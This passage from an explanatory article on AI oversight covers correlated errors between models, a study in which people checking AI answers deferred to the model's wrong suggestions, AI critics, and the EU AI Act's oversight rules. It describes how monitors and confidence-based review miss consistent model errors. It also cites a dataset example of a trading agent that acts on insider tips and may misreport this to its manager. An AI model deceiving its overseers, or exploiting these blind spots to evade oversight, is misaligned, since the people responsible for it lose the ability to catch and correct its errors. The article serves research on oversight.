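| Errors each reviewer finds | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Errors both find | 32.4 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Errors neither finds | 0.4 | 19.6 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 40 | 64 |

The formula estimates a total of 64 errors when it is applied to both kinds together. The reviewers have found 60, so they would believe that only 4 remain. In fact 20 remain, and nearly all of them match expectations. If the reviewers can sort the errors they found, estimating the two kinds separately gives the right totals. But no version of the formula can count a kind of error that neither reviewer would ever notice, so it is safest to treat estimates from two reviewers as a minimum.

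### When the second reader is another model

A second AI model costs less than a second radiologist, and many companies already use one model to check another. But models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. It also reports that more accurate models tended to have more closely correlated errors.

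Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different developers solves the problem. They had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, using both the models' written answers and probes of their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share also depends on how often each model is wrong, and a model from a more distant family might be less accurate.

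Adding more models helps less than one would expect from their number. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two.

They also propose asking each model about a statement and its opposite, a check that needs no answer key. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. However, the check can't detect the mistake of a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. Prior-driven errors would often be of this kind. For example, a model that reports "no pneumothorax" on every film will probably also reject the statement that a pneumothorax is present.

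A model's mistakes overlap less with people's than with another model's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between a model's errors and those of people working without AI. A person can therefore be a more useful second reader than another model, even if that model is more accurate.

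### How AI help made people's errors more like the model's

Shi and colleagues tested whether people and AI together could oversee AI better than either could alone. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The raters judged, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

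The groups working without AI were right on 62.5% of questions, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

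| Groups' accuracy, without AI → with AI | Sonnet's three answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Unsafe robot plans, described in detail | 89.7% → 81.2% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, which hid that people corrected a much smaller share of the model's errors. With help, people did better on questions the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. They also approved more of the safe robot plans, but more of the unsafe ones too.

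These comparisons are observational. Each condition came from a separate study, and the records don't establish that people were assigned at random. The result for robot plans is especially uncertain, because only 11 people judged those tasks without AI. Still, if the groups with AI help had just been less able, they should have done worse whether the model was right or wrong. Instead, they did worse where it was wrong and better where it was right, as would happen if people followed the model.

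Offering alternatives did not prevent this. People who picked from a list of answers couldn't see which one was Sonnet's top answer. Even so, when that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about culture it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

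In one example, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The dataset's label for the report was "not deceptive". All three people who reviewed it without AI agreed with that label. All three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called the report deceptive, and they were less confident than the first group. They seem to have had doubts and followed the suggestion anyway.

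### Choosing between the person and the model

An organisation could also collect answers from both the person and the model and use software to choose one, usually by comparing how confident each is. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination afterwards, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model alone. Some combinations improved, but the rules missed most of the possible gain.

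This happens partly because confidence scores do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, and partly because the model can be consistently wrong. One rule compared the agreement among the people's answers with the agreement among the model's answers, and chose the model in a tie. On 39 questions about unsafe robot plans, the people were right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule discarded the people's corrections. Auditing only low-confidence outputs has the same weakness.

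Sending a case to human review also does little good if the AI then influences the reviewer. The rules would have sent the trading question to people, who would have corrected Sonnet's error if they worked alone, but not if they saw its suggestions first. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence without its own verdict. They recommend testing this approach on questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly.

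### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's output and describes them to a person. When an error matches the reviewer's expectations, a critic could give the reviewer a specific reason to look, which they would otherwise lack. A reviewer can check a claim like "The code never subtracts refunds" more easily than a whole program.

The evidence is mixed and mostly old. In their review, Shi and colleagues report that CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find bugs in code, improved people's performance, but that people using it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also report that a related method called debate, in which two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, helps mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

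Critics may also miss the same things as the models they check. The AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested did worst on omissions, and failing to report a pneumothorax is an omission. Before relying on a critic, a hospital could test it with seeded errors of both kinds and count its false alarms. It could also keep sending human reviewers a random sample of the outputs the critic passes.

### The European Union's oversight rules

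The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also supply the systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

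Awareness is a modest goal, because general warnings did little to help people find particular errors. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. An organisation could measure this by planting errors on purpose and running random audits.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where this requirement is considered disproportionate. The rule is a form of double reading, but both people start from the match that the system proposed, so their mistakes may be correlated.

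Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, these duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they will take effect on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
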